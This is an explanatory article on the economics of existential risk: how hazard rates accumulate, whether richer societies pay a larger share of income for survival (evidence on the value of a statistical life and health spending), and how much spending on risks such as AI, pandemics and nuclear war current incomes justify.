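# Economic growth and society's willingness to pay for reducing existential risk

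## Existential risk, growth and how the two are measured

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. For most of history, only natural events could have caused one. Economic growth changed that, because the technology behind rising incomes also let people build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens. Although these dangers seem to be a reason for a society that wants to survive to grow more slowly, some economists argue that further growth makes long-run survival more likely, because richer people will give up more consumption to stay alive.

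Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, trace the worry about growth to the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth, and see it again in the 2023 calls to pause AI development. Aschenbrenner had earlier illustrated it in *Securing posterity*, an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, with the example of the first nuclear test. Some of the physicists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was "extremely unlikely", but some later invention may not turn out so well.

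The case for growth has three steps:

1. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive matters more. Their willingness to pay for safety, meaning the consumption they would give up for a stated cut in risk, goes up.
2. What they pay lowers the risk. A society can pay by funding the detection of new diseases, for example, or by forgoing a profitable but dangerous way of making something.
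3. Faster growth brings nearer the day when society is rich enough to pay on a large scale, so it spends fewer years in danger.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quoted this reasoning from the essay soon after the essay appeared. Aschenbrenner put the conclusion more bluntly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same idea as a bargain in which society accepts a larger risk each year in return for fewer risky years.

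Economic growth may fail to reduce existential risk even if it leads people to value safety more. They may still spend too little on safety, or the danger may grow faster than any spending can contain. Faster growth also brings dangerous inventions sooner, along with the wealth. The dispute is therefore about how quickly danger grows relative to wealth and spending on safety, and settling it requires measuring both danger and prosperity.

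### From the time of perils to an economic model

Philosophers and scientists described the predicament before economists modelled it. Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present the hinge of history and wrote that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acted wisely. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) collects these passages and credits the phrase "time of perils" to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1994 Sagan imagined that species on many planets might discover science and soon gain the power to alter their worlds. Some would survive by setting limits on what they may do, and the rest would perish.

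A time of perils is a temporary period of high existential risk followed by lasting safety. The weak point of this hypothesis is the claim that safety will follow. MacAskill mentions two possible reasons it might, that wisdom may catch up with technology or that people may settle other planets, and he remarks that Parfit, in his written work, simply asserts the importance of our own time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge a similar complaint from the philosopher David Thorstad, that the hypothesis has mostly lacked a strong defence, and respond with an economic argument.

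Research on existential risk and growth grew out of research on pollution. Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, modelled an economy in which pollution first rises and then falls as incomes grow, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asked how the theory of growth changes when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. Aschenbrenner built on Jones's paper.

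Aschenbrenner, then a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, announced a preliminary draft in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), extended Jones's reasoning from the deaths of individuals to the end of civilisation. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute issued a version as a working paper in 2020. In December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner followed it with a rewritten paper that has a simpler economy and a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who sets policy for the whole society. Their revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), dated 23 December, turns to which rate of technological growth carries the least risk.

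### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

All these versions measure existential risk by a hazard rate, δ, which is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If δ stays at 0.1%, civilisation survives a century with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. The probability of survival falls to 37% over a thousand years and to about one in 22,000 over ten thousand. It keeps falling toward zero even though the risk in any single year stays small.

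Multiplying year by year gets clumsy once the hazard rate starts to move, so economists add instead. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. On a graph of the hazard rate against time, it is the area under the curve. The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is then

S = e^(−X),

where e is about 2.718. The formula also works for a limited stretch of time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a hazard of 0.01 a month for one year. Twelve such months add up to 0.12, so the chance that the year ends in catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. It comes out a little under 12% because the danger in the later months threatens only a world that has survived the earlier ones. Cumulative risk is not itself a probability and can exceed 1: in another of Gan's examples, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

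Aschenbrenner's first draft and his later paper with Trammell both point out that lasting survival has a positive probability only if X is finite. For X to be finite, the hazard rate must fall toward zero fast enough. The table compares three imaginary societies whose hazard rates all start at 0.1% a year.

| Path of the hazard rate | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives for ever |
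|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Falls to a half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| Halves every 100 years | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

After a century, the two societies with falling hazard rates have the same probability of having survived, to the nearest percentage point. Yet one of them is certain to destroy itself eventually, because its hazard rate approaches zero so slowly that the yearly risks add up without limit. A hundred years of improving safety would therefore not be enough to show that a society had left its time of perils behind.

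In these models, surviving "for ever" means only that civilisation never destroys itself, because the hazard rate covers only catastrophes that people cause. An asteroid could still end it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 a year, far lower than a man-made hazard rate of 0.1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived that estimate in 2019 from the record of large natural catastrophes and how long mammal species typically survive.

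The slogan about stagnation rests on the arithmetic in the top row of the table. A society that stops developing keeps whatever hazard rate it has, and a constant rate above zero is eventually fatal. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which amounts to setting that rate at exactly zero. But a fatal outcome can take a very long time. At 0.1% a year, which is only an illustration of today's rate, a stagnant society will more likely than not be gone within 700 years, while at one in a million a year it has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand. How alarming stagnation looks therefore depends on today's hazard rate and on how far ahead one looks.

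### What growth is worth, and when

Prosperity is easier to measure than existential risk. The usual measure is consumption per person, the value of the goods and services an average person uses in a year, adjusted for inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance British officials follow when comparing present and future costs, assumes that consumption per person will grow by 2% a year. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommends 1.5%. Consumption per person doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 47 years at 1.5%.

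Each additional unit of consumption adds less to welfare, or utility, than the one before, so doubling consumption does not double welfare. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. For example, heating one room of a cold house makes winter much more comfortable, but heating a spare bedroom when four other rooms are already warm adds little.

The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast the benefit of an extra pound shrinks as consumption rises. In the standard formula, an extra pound is worth c^(−γ) to someone whose consumption is c. If a cleaner who lives on £20,000 a year and a surgeon who lives on £80,000 each receive £100, the cleaner benefits four times as much as the surgeon when γ is 1, and sixteen times as much when γ is 2.

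When γ equals 1, a case economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2, for instance, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so all future doublings together are worth only twice as much as the next one. When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last, and utility has no ceiling.

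British estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility are mostly 1 or slightly higher. The Treasury uses 1.0 and mentions published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Freeman and Groom consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible and recommend 1.25. At that value, each doubling of consumption adds 84% as much utility as the previous one, so utility has an upper limit, but it is far above today's level. These figures are meant for appraising ordinary public spending, and applying them to people many times richer than today's is an extrapolation. According to the Treasury, the benefit of extra years of life does not decline as incomes rise, whereas the benefit of extra consumption does. Survival is therefore worth more to richer people when measured in consumption.

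The other parameter is the discount rate, ρ, the yearly rate at which the planner gives less weight to welfare merely because it comes later. Someone who prefers a holiday this summer to an equally enjoyable one next summer, just because it comes sooner, is discounting in this way. The Treasury sets this pure time preference at 0.5% a year. Freeman and Groom would keep it there, though they note that it is zero under some views of welfare, with fairness between generations dealt with separately. At 0.5%, welfare a century from now counts 61% as much as the same welfare today, compared with 14% at a rate of 2%.

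The Treasury's better-known rate of 3.5% applies to money and adds two items to the 0.5%. The first is a 2% allowance for growth, since a pound will mean less to richer descendants. The second is 1% for "catastrophic risk", which covers unpredictable risks in general, such as disruption from natural disasters, and includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with incomes. The 1% is not an estimate of the annual risk of extinction. An extinction risk of 1% a year would leave civilisation a 37% chance of surviving the century.

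In Aschenbrenner's first draft, welfare t years from now has a weight of e^(−ρt) multiplied by the probability that civilisation survives until then. A constant hazard rate, δ, therefore works just like an increase in the rate of impatience, ρ. With ρ at 2% and δ at 0.1%, the weight on the future shrinks by 2.1% a year. But a society can spend money to lower δ, whereas ρ describes how much it cares about the future. At a ρ of 2%, welfare a thousand years away counts for about two billionths of welfare today, so a planner with that discount rate gives almost no weight to the right-hand columns of the table. Aschenbrenner chose this case because he observed that most people care little about humanity's distant future, and he wanted to know what happens to existential risk when such people decide how much to spend on safety. Any lasting safety they achieve will be a by-product of protecting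 themselves and the next few generations.

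## Why people pay more for survival as they grow richer

People who care mainly about themselves and the next few generations will pay for safety according to how much they value their own survival. Economists measure this using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is a person's willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. A bus driver who would pay at most $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year has a VSL of $10 million. Ten thousand drivers like her would together pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death, though none of them needs to own that much.

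Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses $10 million as the typical value of a statistical life (VSL) for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. That makes a year of life worth $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. The figure is uncertain. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* (2025) puts the American VSL at $8.5 million, which would make the ratio a little over five. The argument about growth depends less on whether the ratio is five or six today than on whether it rises as people grow richer.

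### How the value of a year of life depends on consumption

The relative value of a life-year, v(c), is this ratio for someone whose consumption is c. Let u(c) be the utility of a year alive at that consumption, and set the utility of being dead at zero. Someone who loses the year then loses u(c). An extra dollar adds u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, so the year is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. Dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption:

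v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c).

The denominator of v is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar added only as much utility as the last one. Because marginal utility diminishes, the year is usually worth more than that, so v is usually above 1.

To see how v changes with income, Jones uses a standard utility function,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where γ is the curvature of utility and ū is a constant. When γ is 1, the natural logarithm of c replaces the second term. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without a positive ū life would be worse than death. In that case ū is also the ceiling that utility approaches as consumption grows. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), and putting this into the formula for v gives

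v(c) = ū c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or v(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

When γ is 1, v rises slowly as consumption grows, because a year of life gets a little better while a further 1% of consumption is worth the same as before. When γ is above 1, each further 1% is worth less and less, so v rises much faster.

The table sets today's average American consumption at 1 and chooses ū so that v is 6 at that level. ū is then 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. The second row uses Freeman and Groom's 1.25.

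| Curvature, γ | v at half of today's consumption | v today | v at twice today's consumption | v at four times today's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.25 | 4.4 | 6 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 6 | 25.5 | 103.5 |

In the "twice" column, a level that 2% annual growth would reach in 35 years, a year of life is worth about $535,000 if γ is 1 and just over $1 million if γ is 2.

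The steeper rows give implausible results at low incomes. Jones repeats the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that v should not fall below 1, because anyone would give up a year's consumption to be alive for that year. With γ at 2, v drops below 1 when consumption is under about $11,400 a year, and below zero under about $5,700, which implies that life at that level is worse than death. Many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. A γ of 2 with a single fixed ū therefore cannot describe the whole world, which is a reason for caution about using it to predict the behaviour of people far richer than today's.

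A high value of life today also does not prove that the value will rise relative to income. *Risk-Aversion Sets Life Value*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, analyzes a simpler case without the constant ū and with γ below 1. Someone whose utility is the square root of consumption then values a year of life at two years' income, however rich she becomes. Likewise, a γ of five-sixths would produce today's v of 6, and v would stay at 6 as income grew.

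### What the formula predicts

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If consumption keeps pace with income and the number of years left stays the same, the formula puts this elasticity at

γ + 1/v.

A 1% rise in consumption raises the utility of a year of life by 1/v percent and lowers the marginal utility of consumption by γ percent. Both changes raise the year's dollar value. With v at 6, that value rises by about 1.2% if γ is 1 and about 2.2% if γ is 2.

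If the income elasticity of willingness to pay is exactly 1, people whose income doubles will pay twice as much for the same small cut in risk, which is the same share of their income. If it is above 1, they will pay a larger share as they grow richer, and if it is below 1, a smaller one. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark that "safety is a luxury", they assume that the share rises.

### Comparing rich and poor people

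Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. If loggers earn more than otherwise similar workers in safer jobs, economists treat the difference as pay for the extra risk of death. Other estimates come from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a safer product or treatment.

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates from 68 wage studies, 43 of them American. Across the American studies, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rose less than in proportion to income, with an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7. Across 13 other countries, it rose roughly in proportion. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* draws on 3,870 estimates from 276 studies, including surveys, in 49 countries. In comparisons across countries, the elasticity was 1.0 to 1.1. The OECD recommends using 1 as a default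 and testing 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

These results fit the formula badly. Subtracting 1/v from an elasticity of 1 gives a γ of five-sixths, and v then stays constant as income grows. The American results imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.5. Viscusi and Masterman also found a higher elasticity among the lowest VSLs (2.6 at the fifth percentile) than among the highest (0.35 at the ninety-fifth). The formula allows the elasticity to fall as people grow richer, but never below γ. Low elasticities among the rich are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the argument, because the argument concerns societies richer than any today.

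The wage data are weak, however. For wages to reveal the price of danger, workers must know the risks of different jobs and be free to choose between them. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, disputes that dangerous work pays more. Some studies find that it pays less, which produces a negative VSL. Viscusi and Masterman dropped 72 such estimates and the OECD dropped 93, because their method uses logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers. The average VSL was also higher in Viscusi and Masterman's foreign studies than in their American ones, at $15.6 million against $13.0 million, although the foreign workers earned about a third less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to researchers selectively publishing estimates that seemed believable next to American figures. They corrected for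 it statistically, but their elasticities depend on how well the correction works.

### Following one population over time

Rich and poor Americans today share hospitals, regulators and many habits. Economic growth changes all of these together, so following one population as it grows richer is a closer test of how growth affects what people will pay for survival. Few researchers have had the data to do this.

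Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, combined five American censuses with records of fatal accidents by industry. Among full-time male workers aged 18 to 45, the VSL rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. It grew faster than national income per person, with an elasticity of 1.5 or 1.7 depending on how they modelled wages, which corresponds to a γ of 1.3 to 1.5. They consider the rise a lower bound, partly because benefits, which wage data miss, had become a larger share of workers' compensation. But they had only five dates to compare. They also point out that longer and healthier retirements make survival more valuable at any income, and Americans' health improved over the same forty years.

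*Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) found that the value of a statistical life (VSL) in Taiwan increased fivefold between 1982 and 1997, while household earnings rose by 60%. A direct comparison gives an income elasticity of two to five. But a worker's VSL depends partly on their choice of job, which sets both their wage and their risk. When Hammitt and colleagues allowed for this, the elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. Costa and Kahn made no such correction to their American estimate, which Hammitt and colleagues consider vulnerable to the same problem.

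Surveys avoid the problem of job choice. In *Valuing mortality risk in China*, Hammitt, Geng and colleagues (2019) interviewed 997 residents of Chengdu in 2005 and another 1,051 in 2016. The average value of a statistical life (VSL) rose from about $22,000 to $550,000 while median income roughly tripled, an income elasticity of about 3. At the paper's exchange rate, the earlier VSL equalled about 15 years of median income and the later one more than 100. Fifteen years of income is implausibly low for adults who mostly had decades left to live, so the first survey probably understated what people would pay. The OECD reports that two identical surveys in the Czech Republic, five years apart, produced an elasticity of only 0.77.

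| Comparison | Income elasticity of the VSL | Implied γ, if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| American wage studies (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Wage studies in 13 other countries (Viscusi and Masterman) | about 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Wage studies and surveys in 49 countries (OECD) | 1.0–1.1 | 0.8–1.0 |
| United States, 1940–1980 (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Taiwan, 1982–1997, uncorrected (Hammitt and colleagues) | 2–5 | 1.8–4.8 |
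| Taiwan, 1982–1997, corrected for job choice (Hammitt and colleagues) | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Chengdu, 2005–2016 (Hammitt and colleagues) | about 3 | 2.8 |

Every elasticity in the table is above zero, which supports the claim that richer people will pay more dollars to stay alive. It remains unproven that they will also pay a larger share of their income. Comparisons between people at one date do not refute this, because they leave out whatever changes for everyone as a country develops. Comparisons over time include those changes but attribute their effects to income, so they may exaggerate the effect of income itself. The OECD tried to isolate changes within countries in its own data and got an elasticity of 1.6, but the confidence interval, from −1.5 to 4.8, is too wide to settle the question. A γ of 2 is therefore a much stronger response to income than most of the evidence on the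 VSL supports.

As countries develop, what money can buy changes. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) reverse the usual calculation and use the growth of the VSL to infer how much better life has become. They estimate that an American's lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a fixed utility function of the kind in the formula suggests that it roughly doubled. They stress new and better goods, and a slide presentation of the same work gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy banker who died of an infection in 1836, when no money could buy an antibiotic. If they are right, new inventions may keep making life more valuable even where extra spending on existing goods adds little. But the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. With a rate four percentage points higher than the one they use, the same method implies that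 lifetime utility has fallen by more than half.

### Estimates of γ from other behaviour

Curvature affects many decisions besides those about safety. Someone for whom extra money quickly loses its value will insure heavily, for instance, and will work fewer hours after a pay rise. In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, Raj Chetty (2006) estimated γ from 33 studies of how hours of work respond to wages and income, and found an average of about 1. For γ to exceed 2, higher wages would have to reduce work more sharply than any of the studies found.

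People's choices about financial risk suggest higher values. Hammitt and colleagues cite a review in which the lowest estimates are around 1 and many are above 5. The estimates vary partly because researchers use the same name for three things: how much people dislike risk, how willing they are to postpone consumption, and how much more they value a dollar for the poor than a dollar for the rich. The standard utility function uses one number for all three, but people may invest cautiously without being especially willing to postpone consumption.

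Kaplow noted in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* that a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) well above 1, as found in financial markets, conflicts with the evidence on safety. It implies an equally high income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL), but the estimates available to Kaplow were 0.5 to 0.6. Even a γ somewhat below 1 is hard to reconcile with those estimates. One possible explanation, mentioned by Hammitt and colleagues, is that the elasticity can be lower than γ if people can change their working hours. Otherwise, either the VSL studies or the standard utility function must be wrong, and choosing γ from financial data alone would hide this conflict.

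### The rising share of health spending

Health care offers a test on a larger scale, because people spend much of their health budget on staying alive. Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, asked whether Americans were devoting more of their income to health simply because they had grown richer. In the simplest version of their model, a person divides income between health, which lengthens life, and everything else. The best division satisfies

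health spending / other consumption = η × v(c),

where η is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1%. Suppose that η is 0.03. With v at 6, a person should spend 18 cents on health for every dollar of other consumption, or about 15% of the total. If consumption doubles, the best share rises to 17% when γ is 1 and to 28% when γ is 2. It rises less if medicine runs into diminishing returns, because η then falls.

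Hall and Jones projected that the best share of GDP for the United States to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. Actual spending has not followed that path. According to the US national health accounts, health care rose from about 13% of GDP in 2000 to about 17% in 2010, but was still below 18% in 2023, although incomes had continued to grow. The slowdown does not strictly refute the projection, which concerns what people ought to spend. But it weakens the case that income has such a strong effect, because the rise in actual spending was the main reason to believe it.

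*The rising premium of life part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a roughly 13.5-fold increase in health spending per person since 1950, after inflation, with a fourfold increase in income in wealthy countries. If income explained all of the increase in spending, the income elasticity of health spending would be about 1.9. According to the post, income probably doesn't explain all of it. There is weak evidence that middle-income countries today value life more than rich countries did at the same income, which suggests that attitudes or medicine have changed as well.

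Health spending could also have grown for reasons other than rising income. Doctors can now treat conditions that were once untreatable, insurance shields patients from the bill, and hospitals must raise wages to compete with industries where productivity grows faster. Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2013), in *Income and Health Spending*, tried to isolate the effect of income by studying parts of the American South that became richer or poorer as oil prices changed. Health spending rose by 0.7% for each 1% rise in local income, and the upper end of their confidence interval was 1.1%. They concluded that income was unlikely to be a major reason for the rising share of income spent on health. Their estimate may miss some of the effect of national growth, since a whole country's wealth can pay for new treatments that one region's cannot. Still, it is better evidence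 about income than the national trend, and it suggests that the share would have risen much less if only income had changed.

### Catastrophes that leave the survivors poorer

The link between income and willingness to pay also depends on the kind of harm a catastrophe does. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck study disasters that reduce everyone's consumption by some percentage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the share of consumption people would give up to avoid such a loss does not depend on how rich they are.

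Suppose that there is a 10% chance of losing a fifth of this year's consumption. If γ is 1, someone who would give up a share w to remove the danger satisfies

ln((1 − w)c) = 0.9 ln c + 0.1 ln(0.8c).

Consumption, c, cancels out, so w is 2.2% at every income, or 2.4% if γ is 2.

When the risk is a 1% chance of losing the whole year through death, rather than a loss of income, richer people would give up a larger share of their consumption to remove it. With γ at 2 and v at 6, an average American would give up 5.7% of the year's consumption, and someone twice as rich would give up 11.5%. With γ at 1, the figures are 5.8% and 6.5%. The share rises because death removes all the utility of being alive, including the constant ū, which does not scale with consumption and so does not cancel.

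In later work, Martin and Pindyck also consider catastrophes that kill people, and treat the deaths as equivalent to a proportional cut in consumption. The size of that cut depends on v. If v rises with income, a cut that correctly represents a million deaths today will be too small for a richer society.

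## How much safety today's incomes already justify

At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones (2025) uses this arithmetic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to ask what share of its income a society should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. His main calculation counts only the value people place on their own survival, not the value of future generations.

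### The choice between consumption and safety

In Jones's model, a person spends an amount m on safety and consumes the rest of their income, c. At the end of the period a catastrophe happens with probability R(m), which falls as m rises. Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of their life, whose discounted utility is V. At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −R′(m) × V.

The left side is the welfare from consuming one more dollar. The right side is the welfare from spending that dollar on safety, which is the resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. If the right side is larger, the person should move a dollar from consumption to safety.

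Let s be the share of income spent on safety. Multiplying both sides by m and dividing by u′(c)c gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on safety rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is V/(u′(c)c), which is roughly v(c) summed over a person's remaining years.

Jones suggests cautious values for all three. He assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He takes the risk itself to be 1% over the next two decades. For the value of remaining life he divides $10 million by average consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180 years of consumption. (This consumption figure is higher than the one in *The A.I. Dilemma*, so each of the 40 remaining years is worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6.) The product is

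0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

and s is also about 1.8%.

### The calibrated results

Effectiveness and risk both change as a society spends more, so Jones also specifies how spending reduces the risk. If a society spends n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

R = R₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ⁿ],

where R₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, R₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a whole year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years, γ is 2, and people discount the future by about 1% a year.

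| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
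| Some value on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption, either because the risk is very small or because money does little to reduce it. Cutting any one of R₀, φ or ξ to a fifth of its baseline value would bring optimal spending to zero.

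### Why effectiveness matters so much

Jones's values for ξ, the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, are not based on data. The simulations draw ξ uniformly from 0 to 0.99, so it averages about half. This choice strongly affects the results. If ξ is 20%, optimal spending is 7.2% of GDP, but if ξ is below about 15%, optimal spending is zero. Above some point, a higher ξ lowers optimal spending because a smaller budget eliminates most of the removable risk.

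The equation also ties the effect of the first dollar to the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. In reality, the first few billion dollars might fund unusually good projects, even if trillions more would achieve little. Other models give no firmer estimate. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving computing power from an AI company's customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. That is a larger proportional cut than in Jones's baseline, but both results come from calibrated simulations.

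Estimates of willingness to pay are much larger when they ignore how effective safety spending is. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the low probabilities they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". But their figure is for eliminating the risk completely, which no available measure can do. It doesn't show how much to spend on measures that might only slightly reduce the risk.

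### A problem with the cost of safety

The shares in the table are too high for the risks Jones assumes. At baseline, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. Jones estimates that people would pay up to 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk.

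The discrepancy comes from the units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones treats the ten years before the danger arrives as one period and credits society with ten years of safety spending, but he compares the value of remaining life with a single year's consumption. Someone who gives up 15.8% of their consumption for a decade gives up ten times as much as the model counts.

With a ten-year period, counting the full cost has the same effect on the best share as dividing the risk by ten. The baseline result then falls from 15.8% to zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though those estimates were not specifically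 for the next ten years. If people value future generations as much as in the last row of the table, even a 1% risk justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year.

The rough product needs the same correction, because it assumes that society does all its spending in one year. Spread over a decade, 1.8% becomes 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. This is still a large sum for a 1% risk, but only because the product also assumes that modest spending is more effective than it is in the calibrated baseline.

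### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also points to what people gave up to avoid dying during the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

The 4% was a loss over a short period, whereas Jones proposes spending every year for a decade. If people would make the same sacrifice per unit of risk, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. The cost should also be compared with the deaths people prevented by giving up income, not with the 0.3%. That benefit depends on how many more would have died if everyone had carried on as normal.

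No one chose the 4% by weighing costs against benefits, and Jones acknowledges there is little reason to think it was the best amount. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic entirely, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The pandemic therefore shows that a rich society will accept a large loss when death is close and visible, but it provides no estimate of how much risk a dollar of AI safety research would remove. People could also lower their own risk of infection by staying at home, while no individual can do much about an existential catastrophe.

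### A list of things to buy

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start with specific measures and their costs. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The programme aims to prevent catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, including some from which humanity would recover.

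Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow $176 billion for a Biden administration plan that includes prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. Another $122 billion would pay for a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Reducing the risks from nuclear weapons and from AI would get up to $10 billion each. The total is about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion to be safe.

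They put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over the decade, based on published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, and assume that the programme would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, this reduction would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is 1.6 times the cost.

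These choices are deliberately unfavourable, apart from the assumed fall in risk. The benefit is over 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and a cut in risk of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic. About 80% of the American years of life saved would belong to people already alive, so their case does not depend on distant generations.

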